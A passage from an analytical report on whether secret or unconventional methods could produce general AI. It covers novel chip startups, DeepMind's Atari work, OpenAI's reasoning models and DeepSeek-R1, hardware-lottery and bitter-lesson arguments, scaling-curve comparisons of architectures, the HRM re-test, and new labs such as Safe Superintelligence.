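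SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025) reported that **Unconventional AI** raised $475 million at a $4.5 billion valuation in December 2025. Its founder, Naveen Rao, had already sold two AI companies. In 2026 it released Un-0, an image generator based on oscillators that synchronize with one another. The system starts the oscillators at random points in their cycles, lets them interact, and records their final positions. A decoder then turns those positions into a picture, as Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* explains.

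Un-0 runs as a software simulation. Unconventional AI had not built a chip when it released Un-0, and its thousandfold energy saving is a projection, according to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture*. That article compares Un-0's results to those of state-of-the-art image models, but the company, quoted by SiliconANGLE, claims only that Un-0 matches leading methods as they were "when they were first published". The released models produce images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels, according to Unconventional AI's *Un-0*. The simulation shows that trained oscillators can generate images, but it doesn't measure energy use on a physical chip, so this claim is also *unresolved*.

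**The Biological Computing Company** raised $25 million in early 2026 to develop computing with living neurons. *Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in 2021 its founders, two neurosurgeons, fed stock prices as electrical patterns into a dish of brain cells and found that the cells recognized patterns in the data. The experiment ran on a real device, but the article gives no accuracy score or comparison with ordinary software. The company now records how neurons respond to data and turns the responses into software, for uses such as improving images. It hopes to have living cells computing in real time in five to ten years.

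Co-founder Alex Ksendzovsky told Garfinkle that the brain is "billions of times" more energy-efficient than silicon. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a computer a billion times less efficient would need 20 gigawatts to do the same work, about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Nobody has established that ratio, and it would not apply to a dish of cells, which also needs warmth, nutrients and electronics to read its signals. The claim that neurons offer an alternative to silicon and transformers is *unresolved*.

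### Cheaper computing and new methods

A new route to general AI would have to provide an ability that known methods lack, or reach the same ability in a fundamentally different way. Most of these chips are instead meant to do familiar calculations more efficiently. Researchers can usually tell which kind a chip is by simulating it on an ordinary computer, as Unconventional AI did. The simulation is slow and expensive, but it produces the same kind of output, so small versions should show signs of any special ability before anyone builds the chip.

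Extropic reasonably replies that it expects its planned clusters to run algorithms at scales that GPUs can't practically simulate, and that some methods may only become useful at that size. Deep learning itself benefited from GPUs, and hardware may partly determine which methods succeed. That is a reason to build the clusters and test them, but so far no method has been shown to become useful this way.

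Lower energy use would also cut the cost of training less than the headline figures suggest. In 2024, researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated that electricity made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing leading models, with chips and staff accounting for most of the rest. On those figures, free electricity would have reduced a $100 million bill by $6 million at most. Energy savings matter more for devices that run on batteries and for data centers that can't get enough power.

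A new chip would let many more groups build leading models only if it delivered more computation per dollar of purchase price. Extropic says its chips can use older manufacturing processes, which could lower that price and perhaps put them outside some chip export rules. However, most of the measured results, including Loihi 2's, come from running models already trained on conventional hardware. Savings from running models more efficiently would let more people use a general AI, but its developers would still have to pay to train it.

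## Which undisclosed ideas did prove out?

At least two undisclosed ideas succeeded, and both extended deep learning. In 2010 DeepMind promised to build general AI before it had a working method to show, and it later became a leading developer. In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI privately developed a way of training language models to reason. Within months of OpenAI releasing a model trained this way, a rival published a method that achieved similar results.

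### What DeepMind told investors

Demis Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010, in a talk in San Francisco on a "systems neuroscience" approach to general AI. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis thought the brain was too subtle for symbolic AI to capture in rules. He compared copying the brain's physical networks to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He wanted to borrow the brain's general methods instead, such as the way it appears to learn by replaying experiences during sleep.

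DeepMind told investors it would solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled in an interview with Stanford's president that this left people "quite confused", according to McDowell (2026). The technical idea was to combine deep learning with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A prominent AI researcher told Hassabis it was "just nonsense", according to a book by Sebastian Mallaby cited in The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future*. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund still paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind in December 2010. At that point DeepMind had only a claim and a general direction, much like Vicarious.

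### How deep reinforcement learning works

DeepMind's first success was a program that learned to play Atari video games. It feeds the last four screens into a neural network, which predicts the total future reward for each joystick action, counting distant rewards for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes picks one at random to discover new tactics. Suppose it predicts 0.50 for moving the bat up, scores nothing right away, and then predicts 0.80 for the best action on the next screen. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, a better estimate for moving up would have been 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79. Training therefore adjusts the network's weights to raise the prediction from 0.50 toward 0.79. Over millions of frames, these adjustments raise the predictions for the earlier moves that led to a point.

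The general formula for the better estimate is

target = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount for delay (0.99 in the example), and the last term is the highest prediction for any action *a*′ on the next screen *s*′. The *Q* gives the method its name, *Q-learning*, and the program its name, deep Q-network (DQN). DQN also stores recent experience and trains on random samples of it, because consecutive frames are too alike to teach much. This resembles the replay during sleep that Hassabis had described.

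The method nearly failed at the start. For two to six months, as Hassabis remembered it, the program lost every game of Pong 21–0. Money was running out, and he wondered whether the company was 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games.

### What Google could check

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described the algorithm and the network's design and reported results on seven games. The table gives average scores, except for the human expert, whose score is the median after about two hours of practice on each game.

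| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | DQN | Human expert |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert in three games and lost badly in the three that most reward long-range planning. The earlier methods in the table relied on features that researchers had designed for Atari, while DQN started from raw pixels. The team used the same network design and learning settings for every game, apart from one small change for Space Invaders, made because the program had been skipping the frames that showed the lasers.

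Most of the components of DeepMind's Atari system were already public. Q-learning and the replay of stored experience both date from around 1990. TD-Gammon, a program with a small neural network, had reached superhuman level at backgammon about 20 years before DeepMind's work. Researchers had largely given up on combining neural networks with reinforcement learning because the approach did less well at chess and Go and training could become unstable. DeepMind also used software from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto had published in 2012. That software required square images, so the team cropped the Atari screens.

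Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson or $650 million according to The Breakdown. Negotiations had taken much of 2013, and Google had seen a demonstration of the Atari player. By the time the sale closed, Google could also read the paper and employed Hinton. It could therefore judge a working system and a published method, far more than the first investors had.

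The 2010 claim counts as *proved out*, but the Atari player alone would not be enough to show that. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and researchers did not report success across 57 Atari games until 2020, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind's current Gemini models also depend on the transformer, which other Google researchers invented. The part of the original idea that lasted was training deep networks with reinforcement learning, which later became the basis of reasoning models.

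### From Q* to o1

Reuters gave the first account of OpenAI's unannounced reasoning work in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), published the week OpenAI's board fired and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two anonymous sources said that staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. One said that a project called Q\*, given vast computing resources, could solve math problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters could not see the letter or verify what Q\* could do. A separate anonymous source then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

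Readers in 2023 had good reason to discount the claims about Q*, since the evidence was a secondhand description of a modest result. Outsiders didn't know the method, and many guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning with A*, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest path.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and involved a special stage of training for models already trained on large amounts of text. OpenAI released a preview of the resulting model, o1, on September 12. OpenAI reported that the full version averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's step-by-step reasoning, but it withheld the details of the training and hid the raw reasoning from users. Its disclosure was *results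 only*, although anyone with access could test the preview on their own questions.

### Why checkable answers produce longer reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a similar model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts with an ordinary language model and trains it on problems whose answers a program can check:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, each with its reasoning first and its final answer last.
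2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. It gives a reward for being right and another for following the format.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

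Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets a reward of 1, and the format reward is the same for all. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets a score of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Training reinforces habits such as checking arithmetic and trying a second approach, because solutions that do so are more likely to end correctly. These habits take more words, so solutions get longer even though this reward doesn't directly favor length. In DeepSeek's first experiment, the model's solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length of a solution late in training, both accuracy and length jumped.

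Better reasoning may not explain all of the extra length. Zichen Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that a common form of the training formula penalized long wrong answers too lightly, which would encourage rambling.

The method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. DeepMind had faced a similar obstacle when its program lost every point at Pong. This requirement may partly explain why the technique became useful only after language models were already fairly good at mathematics.

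### How long the secret lasted

About 14 months passed between the first report of Q* and DeepSeek's publication:

| Date | Event | Months since first report |
|--|--|--|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on Q* | 0 |
| July 2024 | Reuters reports on Strawberry | 8 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 | 10 |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek previews its own reasoning model | 12 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes its recipe and model weights | 14 |

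The 14 months are only a rough measure of how long a secret can last. The count starts when reporters heard about the project, but OpenAI's researchers must have had the idea earlier. It ends when a rival published, although other laboratories may have worked out the method sooner and kept quiet. DeepSeek reproduced the kind of ability o1 had, but OpenAI never released its method, so nobody outside the company can say how closely the two methods match.

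The four months after o1's release are more informative about copying. Once the preview was out, competitors knew that the approach worked and that it used reinforcement learning, so they could avoid many dead ends. DeepSeek also had a head start because it had already published GRPO, the training algorithm it used, in February 2024, seven months before the preview.

DeepMind's interval was longer, 40 months from Hassabis's talk to the Atari paper, but DeepMind had no working method to hide for much of that time. Neither case is much evidence of how long a secret from outside deep learning could be kept. Rivals could guess OpenAI's method because they used nearly the same tools, and a less familiar method might take much longer to reconstruct.

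### Deep learning itself was never secret

Neural networks, the last idea to change the basic way of building AI, developed in public. Researchers had published work on them since the 1950s, and most of the field had given up on them by 2000. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, reports that the remaining believers often replaced the words "neural network" in their papers to avoid offending other scientists. Hinton's university refused for years to hire a second professor to work with him.

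AlexNet changed that in the fall of 2012. In the main image-recognition contest of the time, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for about 15% of images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Hinton and his students described the network in a nine-page paper, then formed a company with three employees and no products. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for the company that December. DeepMind, which could offer only shares, soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google while the price was still rising.

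The bidders could all read the paper, so Google was paying for the three people and their head start. A shortage of data and computing power, along with other researchers' disbelief, had held deep learning back. A forecaster looking for the next paradigm therefore has at least as much reason to search unfashionable published work as to study companies that disclose nothing.

### Judging results without the method

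In October 2026 OpenAI made another partial disclosure, posting 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems, without revealing the model's design or training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the same model had produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow a month earlier. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

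Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so an outsider can confirm a theorem without knowing how the system found it.

People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. According to a passage from Xena quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 results have Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem. The papers without code were at greater risk of error. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)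 reported, and none had Lean code.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. Without the total, readers could not have known whether the model succeeds usually or only occasionally. Soon afterward, seven specialists in computer-checked mathematics concluded that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*).

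The release is not evidence for a secret paradigm, because OpenAI did not claim one. It also reveals little about what made the model so capable. A week before the release, an independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI objected to this kind of secrecy, warning that research with private models could let AI companies get ahead of everyone else. But a start-up could test a secret reasoning engine the same way. If the engine solved a few well-known open problems and Lean accepted the proofs, skeptics would have to take it seriously.

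### Is there a real pattern in the successes?

DeepMind's and OpenAI's successes both extended deep learning and produced results that a program could score early on. Communications of the ACM points out that games suited learning systems because the score is automatic. Grade-school math problems can also be scored automatically.

Two cases chosen because they succeeded can't establish a pattern, but GCRI's list also supports the link to deep learning. GCRI compiled it before most outcomes were known, and the only two projects on it that reached the frontier used deep learning. The definition of *proved out* doesn't guarantee this result, since any kind of system could have qualified by matching the best deep-learning models.

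The evidence that early checkable results predict success is weaker. Every claim that proved out has checkable results by definition, and some failures had them early too. Vicarious and DeepMind both started in 2010, drew on neuroscience and raised money from Thiel. Both presented their first results in the last three months of 2013, and those results held up.

The two companies differed more in how they tested their methods and what they published. DeepMind applied one design to seven games from a benchmark that other researchers had already set up, and published the algorithm at once. Vicarious chose a single task, reading CAPTCHAs, and waited four years to publish. DeepMind's test was better evidence of a general method, and other researchers could build on the algorithm immediately. But DeepMind soon had Google's money and computers, so the comparison can't show how much the method itself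 contributed.

The number of undisclosed ideas that worked is also surely higher than two, because some of the leading developers' unpublished training techniques must contribute to systems that millions of people use. These techniques are improvements within deep learning, and their developers rarely announce them in advance. These companies presumably also try many private ideas that fail, and outsiders hear about few of them, so nobody can calculate a success rate for secret ideas within deep learning.

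## Did the alternatives fail on merit or for lack of scale?

The answer varies by alternative. Symbolic AI had decades of favorable hardware and software, so neglect doesn't explain its failure. The LSTM, an older kind of neural network, fell further behind the transformer as both received more compute. Newer designs such as Mamba came close to the transformer in fair tests, and developers built them into large models. The question is open for methods that don't train neural networks, because fair tests so far have mostly compared neural networks with one another.

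One objection is that the record is unfair because the alternatives had fewer resources. Since about 2012, deep learning has attracted most of the field's funding, chips and researchers, and each success has brought in more. Most of the alternatives on GCRI's list were too small to attempt a large training run, so they were never tested at that scale.

### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

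Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave this objection its best-known form in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. By 1989, researchers had combined image-recognition networks with backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how to adjust each weight, but most of the field took decades to accept deep networks. Ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for games and films, happened to be good at it. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

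Hooker suspects today's hardware is holding back other ideas in the same way. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers optimize for operations that already have paying users. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. Hooker does not argue that deep learning is the wrong route, and she admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

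*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to transformers and suggests that developers might be neglecting other designs, such as text diffusion, which refines a whole block of text at once. Developers have since put more work into text diffusion. Mercury 3 Preview, from a company that specializes in it, scored 61.8% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in October 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% a month later. The comparison can't show which design is better, because nobody matched the two models' training compute.

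Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had drawn a different conclusion from much of the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues that general methods able to use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

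Hooker and Sutton agree that computing power strongly influenced which ideas won, but they disagree about what a failure to scale means. Sutton treats computation as a general resource, so he considers a method worse if it can't use more computation to get better results. Hooker argues that methods depend on particular kinds of hardware, and that a good one may fail because nobody has built the machine it needs. Sutton's chess example gives her some support, since the winning program ran on special hardware.

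Hooker and Sutton also draw different conclusions from the brain. Hooker cites its low energy use and its ability to learn from few examples as signs that other routes may exist. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that designers should supply only general methods for discovering them. His argument implies that the built-in assumptions about objects that helped AXIOM in simple games would eventually hold it back.

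Symbolic AI is a useful test of both views, because Hooker counts it as an earlier winner of the hardware lottery. The main AI programming languages of the 1960s to the 1980s suited logic, as did several of the period's specialized computers, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Symbolic AI had this advantage for decades and still produced no general system, which fits Sutton's explanation better than Hooker's.

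### What a scaling curve shows

As in the test of pulse-based language models, researchers can compare designs fairly by giving them the same data and the same series of compute budgets. A *scaling curve* plots the resulting error against compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual formula:

L(C) = L∞ + A C^−α,

where *L* is the error, *C* is the compute, and L∞ is the error that would remain however much compute the developers used. *A* sets the height of the curve and α its steepness. After subtracting L∞, the curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a version without L∞ and found an α of about 0.05 for transformers. Ten times as much compute therefore reduced the error by about 11%. The formula summarizes measurements over a certain range, and the slope may change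 outside it.

If two designs have parallel lines, one always needs the same multiple of the other's compute, so a small test predicts the result of a large one. If the slopes differ, a single small test can mislead. Suppose design B starts with 10% more removable error than design A, but its α is 0.06 instead of 0.05. B will do worse than A until compute has grown about 14,000-fold, then better. Comparing only two scores would lead a researcher to reject B, but measuring the slopes precisely enough would give them a reason to continue.

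### LSTMs and transformers

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the leading design for language before the transformer. It reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. With the same number of parameters, LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

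*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much compute LSTMs and modern transformers need to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. Because the gap widens with scale, more scale would have weakened the LSTM's case. The LSTM's poor fit with GPUs can't explain the gap either, because the comparison counted arithmetic operations, not chip time. However, the 77-fold figure is an extrapolation, since no model tested had more than 29 million parameters. The team also used a plain, one-layer LSTM without later refinements such as xLSTM.

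Gundlach and colleagues also undid four improvements developers had made to the transformer since 2017. The older version was less efficient, but its slope was nearly the same. Most of the individual changes they tested saved less than half the compute. A steeper slope is evidently much harder to find than a modest saving, and it would be far better evidence for a new paradigm.

### Mamba, RWKV and hybrids

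Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, brought back the fixed-size memory in a form that GPUs handle well. At each token, it calculates what to keep and what to discard. Its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, unlike that of standard attention. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that, in early tests, a Mamba model with three billion parameters beat transformers of its size and matched some twice as large.

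A fixed-size memory can hold only so much. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) trained single-layer Mamba models to memorize pairs of items and then supply the partner of a given item. The models behaved as if they had a limited number of slots, and the items began to interfere with one another when there were too many. A transformer keeps every earlier token available but uses more memory and computation, so there is good reason to combine the two.

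RWKV, another recurrent design, came from an open-source project. The original paper, *RWKV* (2023), compared it with transformers of similar size that had trained on similar amounts of text. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reported that the new version generally matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in English after training on less than a third as many tokens. The two groups used different data, so the design may not account for the whole result. Lack of scale was a handicap here, because the RWKV team didn't have the compute to train its models from scratch and built on earlier versions instead.

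*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tested hybrids under more controlled conditions. It compared transformers, a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, and a mixture of the two at sizes from 60 million to 760 million parameters, with the same data and training settings. The hybrids needed less data and less compute than the transformers to reach the same error, but the slopes of their scaling curves were statistically indistinguishable. Hybrids are therefore a worthwhile improvement within deep learning, though there is no sign so far that their advantage grows with scale.

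Some large models are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) lists Falcon-H1, a 32-billion-parameter model that uses Mamba layers with attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that uses Gated DeltaNet with attention. Moonshot's Kimi Linear is another hybrid. All three keep some full attention, so the recurrent designs count as *absorbed*. The companies behind the strongest proprietary models publish too little about their designs for outsiders to tell whether those models are also hybrids.

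Falcon-H1 appeared 17 months after Mamba, so a new design can evidently attract large training runs if it does well in small ones. Small runs are cheap. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compared designs with up to three billion parameters, using at most 4 × 10^20 FLOP per model. A single GPU sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish a run of that size in less than 12 days. Even a company the size of VERSES could therefore afford to produce a scaling curve, at least if its method can learn from ordinary data.

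The largest training runs use about 250,000 times as much compute as the largest run in that comparison, so a crossover like design B's could still occur anywhere between the two.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, made a much bolder claim than Mamba's developers had. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) presented a small brain-inspired network and described its potential as "a transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems". Unlike most of the companies in earlier sections, Sapient published its method and code with the claim.

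The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two modules, which imitate slow planning and fast detailed work in the brain. It solves a puzzle as follows:

1. The fast module works on the puzzle for several steps while the slow module's state stays fixed.
2. The slow module updates once, using the fast module's result, and this gives the fast module a new starting point.
3. After a few such cycles, the network produces an answer.
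4. The network then starts again from its current internal state and refines the answer, making up to 16 passes in all.

Training adjusts HRM's weights after every pass. Both of its modules consist of transformer blocks, so it is a deep learning model despite its biological inspiration.

HRM had only 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples, without first learning from text. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of puzzles than ARC-AGI-2, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The paper's abstract reports "nearly perfect performance" on difficult Sudoku from 1,000 examples, but HRM solved 55% of the puzzles with that many. The near-perfect result used 3.8 million training examples.

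To support the comparison with the brain, Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied in. They used the *participation ratio*, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Activity spread evenly over ten directions gives a ratio of 10. The slow module's ratio was 2.98 times the fast module's, while in the mouse cortex the ratio in higher regions was about 2.25 times that in lower regions. An untrained copy of HRM showed no such difference between its modules, so training had made them behave differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was only a correlation, so it can't show that the hierarchy improved the scores.

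### What the re-test found

ARC Prize tested HRM on puzzles that Sapient had not seen and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* in August 2025. The table also includes the Tiny Recursive Model, a simplified successor that Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described two months later in *Less is More* (2025).

| Model and test | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
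|--|--|--|--|
| HRM, Sapient's results on public puzzles | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| HRM, ARC Prize's results on hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, public puzzles | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

ARC Prize, which gave the original ARC-AGI-1 score as 41%, considered the drop to 32% larger than usual but still within normal variation. It called 32% impressive for such a small model, but did not regard 2% on the harder set as meaningful progress. Its ablations then showed where the performance came from:

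- **The hierarchy added little.** ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged. The transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning, and matched it when both made a single pass. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of the gap.
- **Repeated refinement added a lot.** Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes doubled it. Refinement mattered most during training, where it improved even the answers that the model later gave in a single pass by more than 15 points.
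- **Most of the learning was specific to the test puzzles.** When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the solved examples that come with the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. HRM could not attempt a puzzle at all unless that puzzle's examples had been part of its training.

The researcher who led the analysis works at Ndea, which shares its founders with ARC Prize and is pursuing a different route to general AI. This could have biased the analysis, but ARC Prize released its code, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's results support the same conclusion. She dropped the biological reasoning and used one two-layer network to update both the working notes and the proposed answer. On the Sudoku test with 1,000 training examples, this network solved 87.4% of puzzles. Using two networks, as HRM does, lowered the score to 82.4%.

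Her experiments also qualify ARC Prize's finding. The repeated steps within each pass had seemed to contribute little, but they proved useful, even without a hierarchy, when training took all of them into account. That change alone raised the Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%.

Repetition was not new, either. ARC Prize compared HRM's refinement loop to the Universal Transformer, a looped transformer from 2018. Kaplan and colleagues tested that design in 2020 and found it slightly better than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters, but it needed more computation. HRM makes the same trade-off, so its parameter count makes it look more efficient than it was. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing parameters reduces their number but not the amount of computation. By Jolicoeur-Martineau's count, HRM's 16 passes are equivalent to 384 layers, and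 on ARC it repeats the process for 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle.

HRM was also unreliable on the kind of task it was built for. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that it could fail a puzzle with only one unknown cell. General-purpose models have since overtaken it by a wide margin, with GPT-6.2 scoring 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Refinement works with such models too. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Poetiq raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by building a refinement loop around it, at about 38 times the cost.

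### Why do different designs perform so similarly?

Hybrids and transformers improve at about the same rate, and an ordinary transformer nearly matched HRM. One explanation is that data and compute largely determine how well all these models perform, so a new design can save some compute but can't change the general trend. Kaplan and colleagues found, for example, that changing a transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected its error only slightly. If this explanation is right, a secret design would probably save a modest amount of compute too.

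The other explanation is that the designs are too similar to one another. They are all many-layered networks, and developers train them on similar data with much the same algorithm. Similar results would then be unsurprising, and would not be evidence about a method that learns in some other way. The LSTM is evidence against the strict form of the first explanation, because it is also a neural network but its slope was different. Since design can matter even among neural networks, it could matter more for other kinds of methods.

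An experiment could separate the two explanations by measuring the scaling curve of a method that does not train a neural network. Researchers would give it and a transformer the same data, the same effort at tuning, and at least five compute budgets spanning a factor of 1,000 or more. They would count operations, so that a poor fit with GPUs did not decide the result. The task would have to be one that neither side had chosen or built knowledge about, such as predicting what happens next in ordinary video. There are three main possible results:

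- **The slopes match.** This would favor a shared bottleneck, since even an unrelated method would be following the same trend.
- **The new method's slope is flatter.** The method would be failing on merit, and a larger budget would only widen the gap.
- **The new method's slope is steeper.** The complaint about lack of scale would be justified, and a larger run would be worth paying for even if the method had lost every test so far.

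Extra computation hardly improves the results of some methods, so they could not have produced a useful scaling curve. Cyc's general theorem prover, for example, had to search so many chains of rules that a somewhat faster computer would have made little difference. Sutton would call that a failure on merit. On Hooker's argument, a very different machine might have made it work, but anyone who claims this would have to describe the machine.

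## What have the new laboratories of 2024 to 2026 shown so far?

None of the new laboratories has yet shown a system that rivals the leading models. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised the most money, has published nothing. Advanced Machine Intelligence has the best-documented approach, although much of the evidence comes from its founder's earlier work at Meta. Most of these companies still plan to train neural networks, so if they succeed, they will probably have extended deep learning.

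FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) uses the term "neolabs" for billion-dollar start-ups founded by researchers who left the big laboratories. Their founders have much stronger records than most of the people on GCRI's list. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper, Yann LeCun pioneered the image-recognition networks that preceded it, and David Silver led the work on AlphaGo.

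| Company | Stated bet | Disclosure | Money raised | Checkable results |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Safe Superintelligence | An unnamed learning principle that would let AI generalize as well as people do | Bare claim | About $8 billion | None |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | Predicting compressed descriptions of the world | Small-scale method | $1.03 billion | Video recognition and simple robot tasks, mostly from before the company existed |
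| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience instead of human examples | Bare claim | $1.1 billion (reported) | None at launch |
| Keen Technologies | Learning continuously from a single stream of experience | Small-scale method | $20 million | Experiments with Atari games on a real console |

Keen dates from 2022, but it belongs with the others because it is pursuing an idea that several of them share.

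### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a month after stepping down as OpenAI's chief scientist. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and says it will get there through "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs", but doesn't describe a method.

Sutskever gave his fullest public account in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that the main weakness of current models is that they generalize far worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming from so few examples, because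 those skills are recent. Sutskever concluded that people must have a better general way of learning.

When Patel asked how a machine might learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He called human learning proof that this is possible, but said neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make it harder. His argument is a reason to look for a better learning method, but it isn't evidence that SSI has found one. Sutskever described the company as investigating whether some promising ideas are correct.

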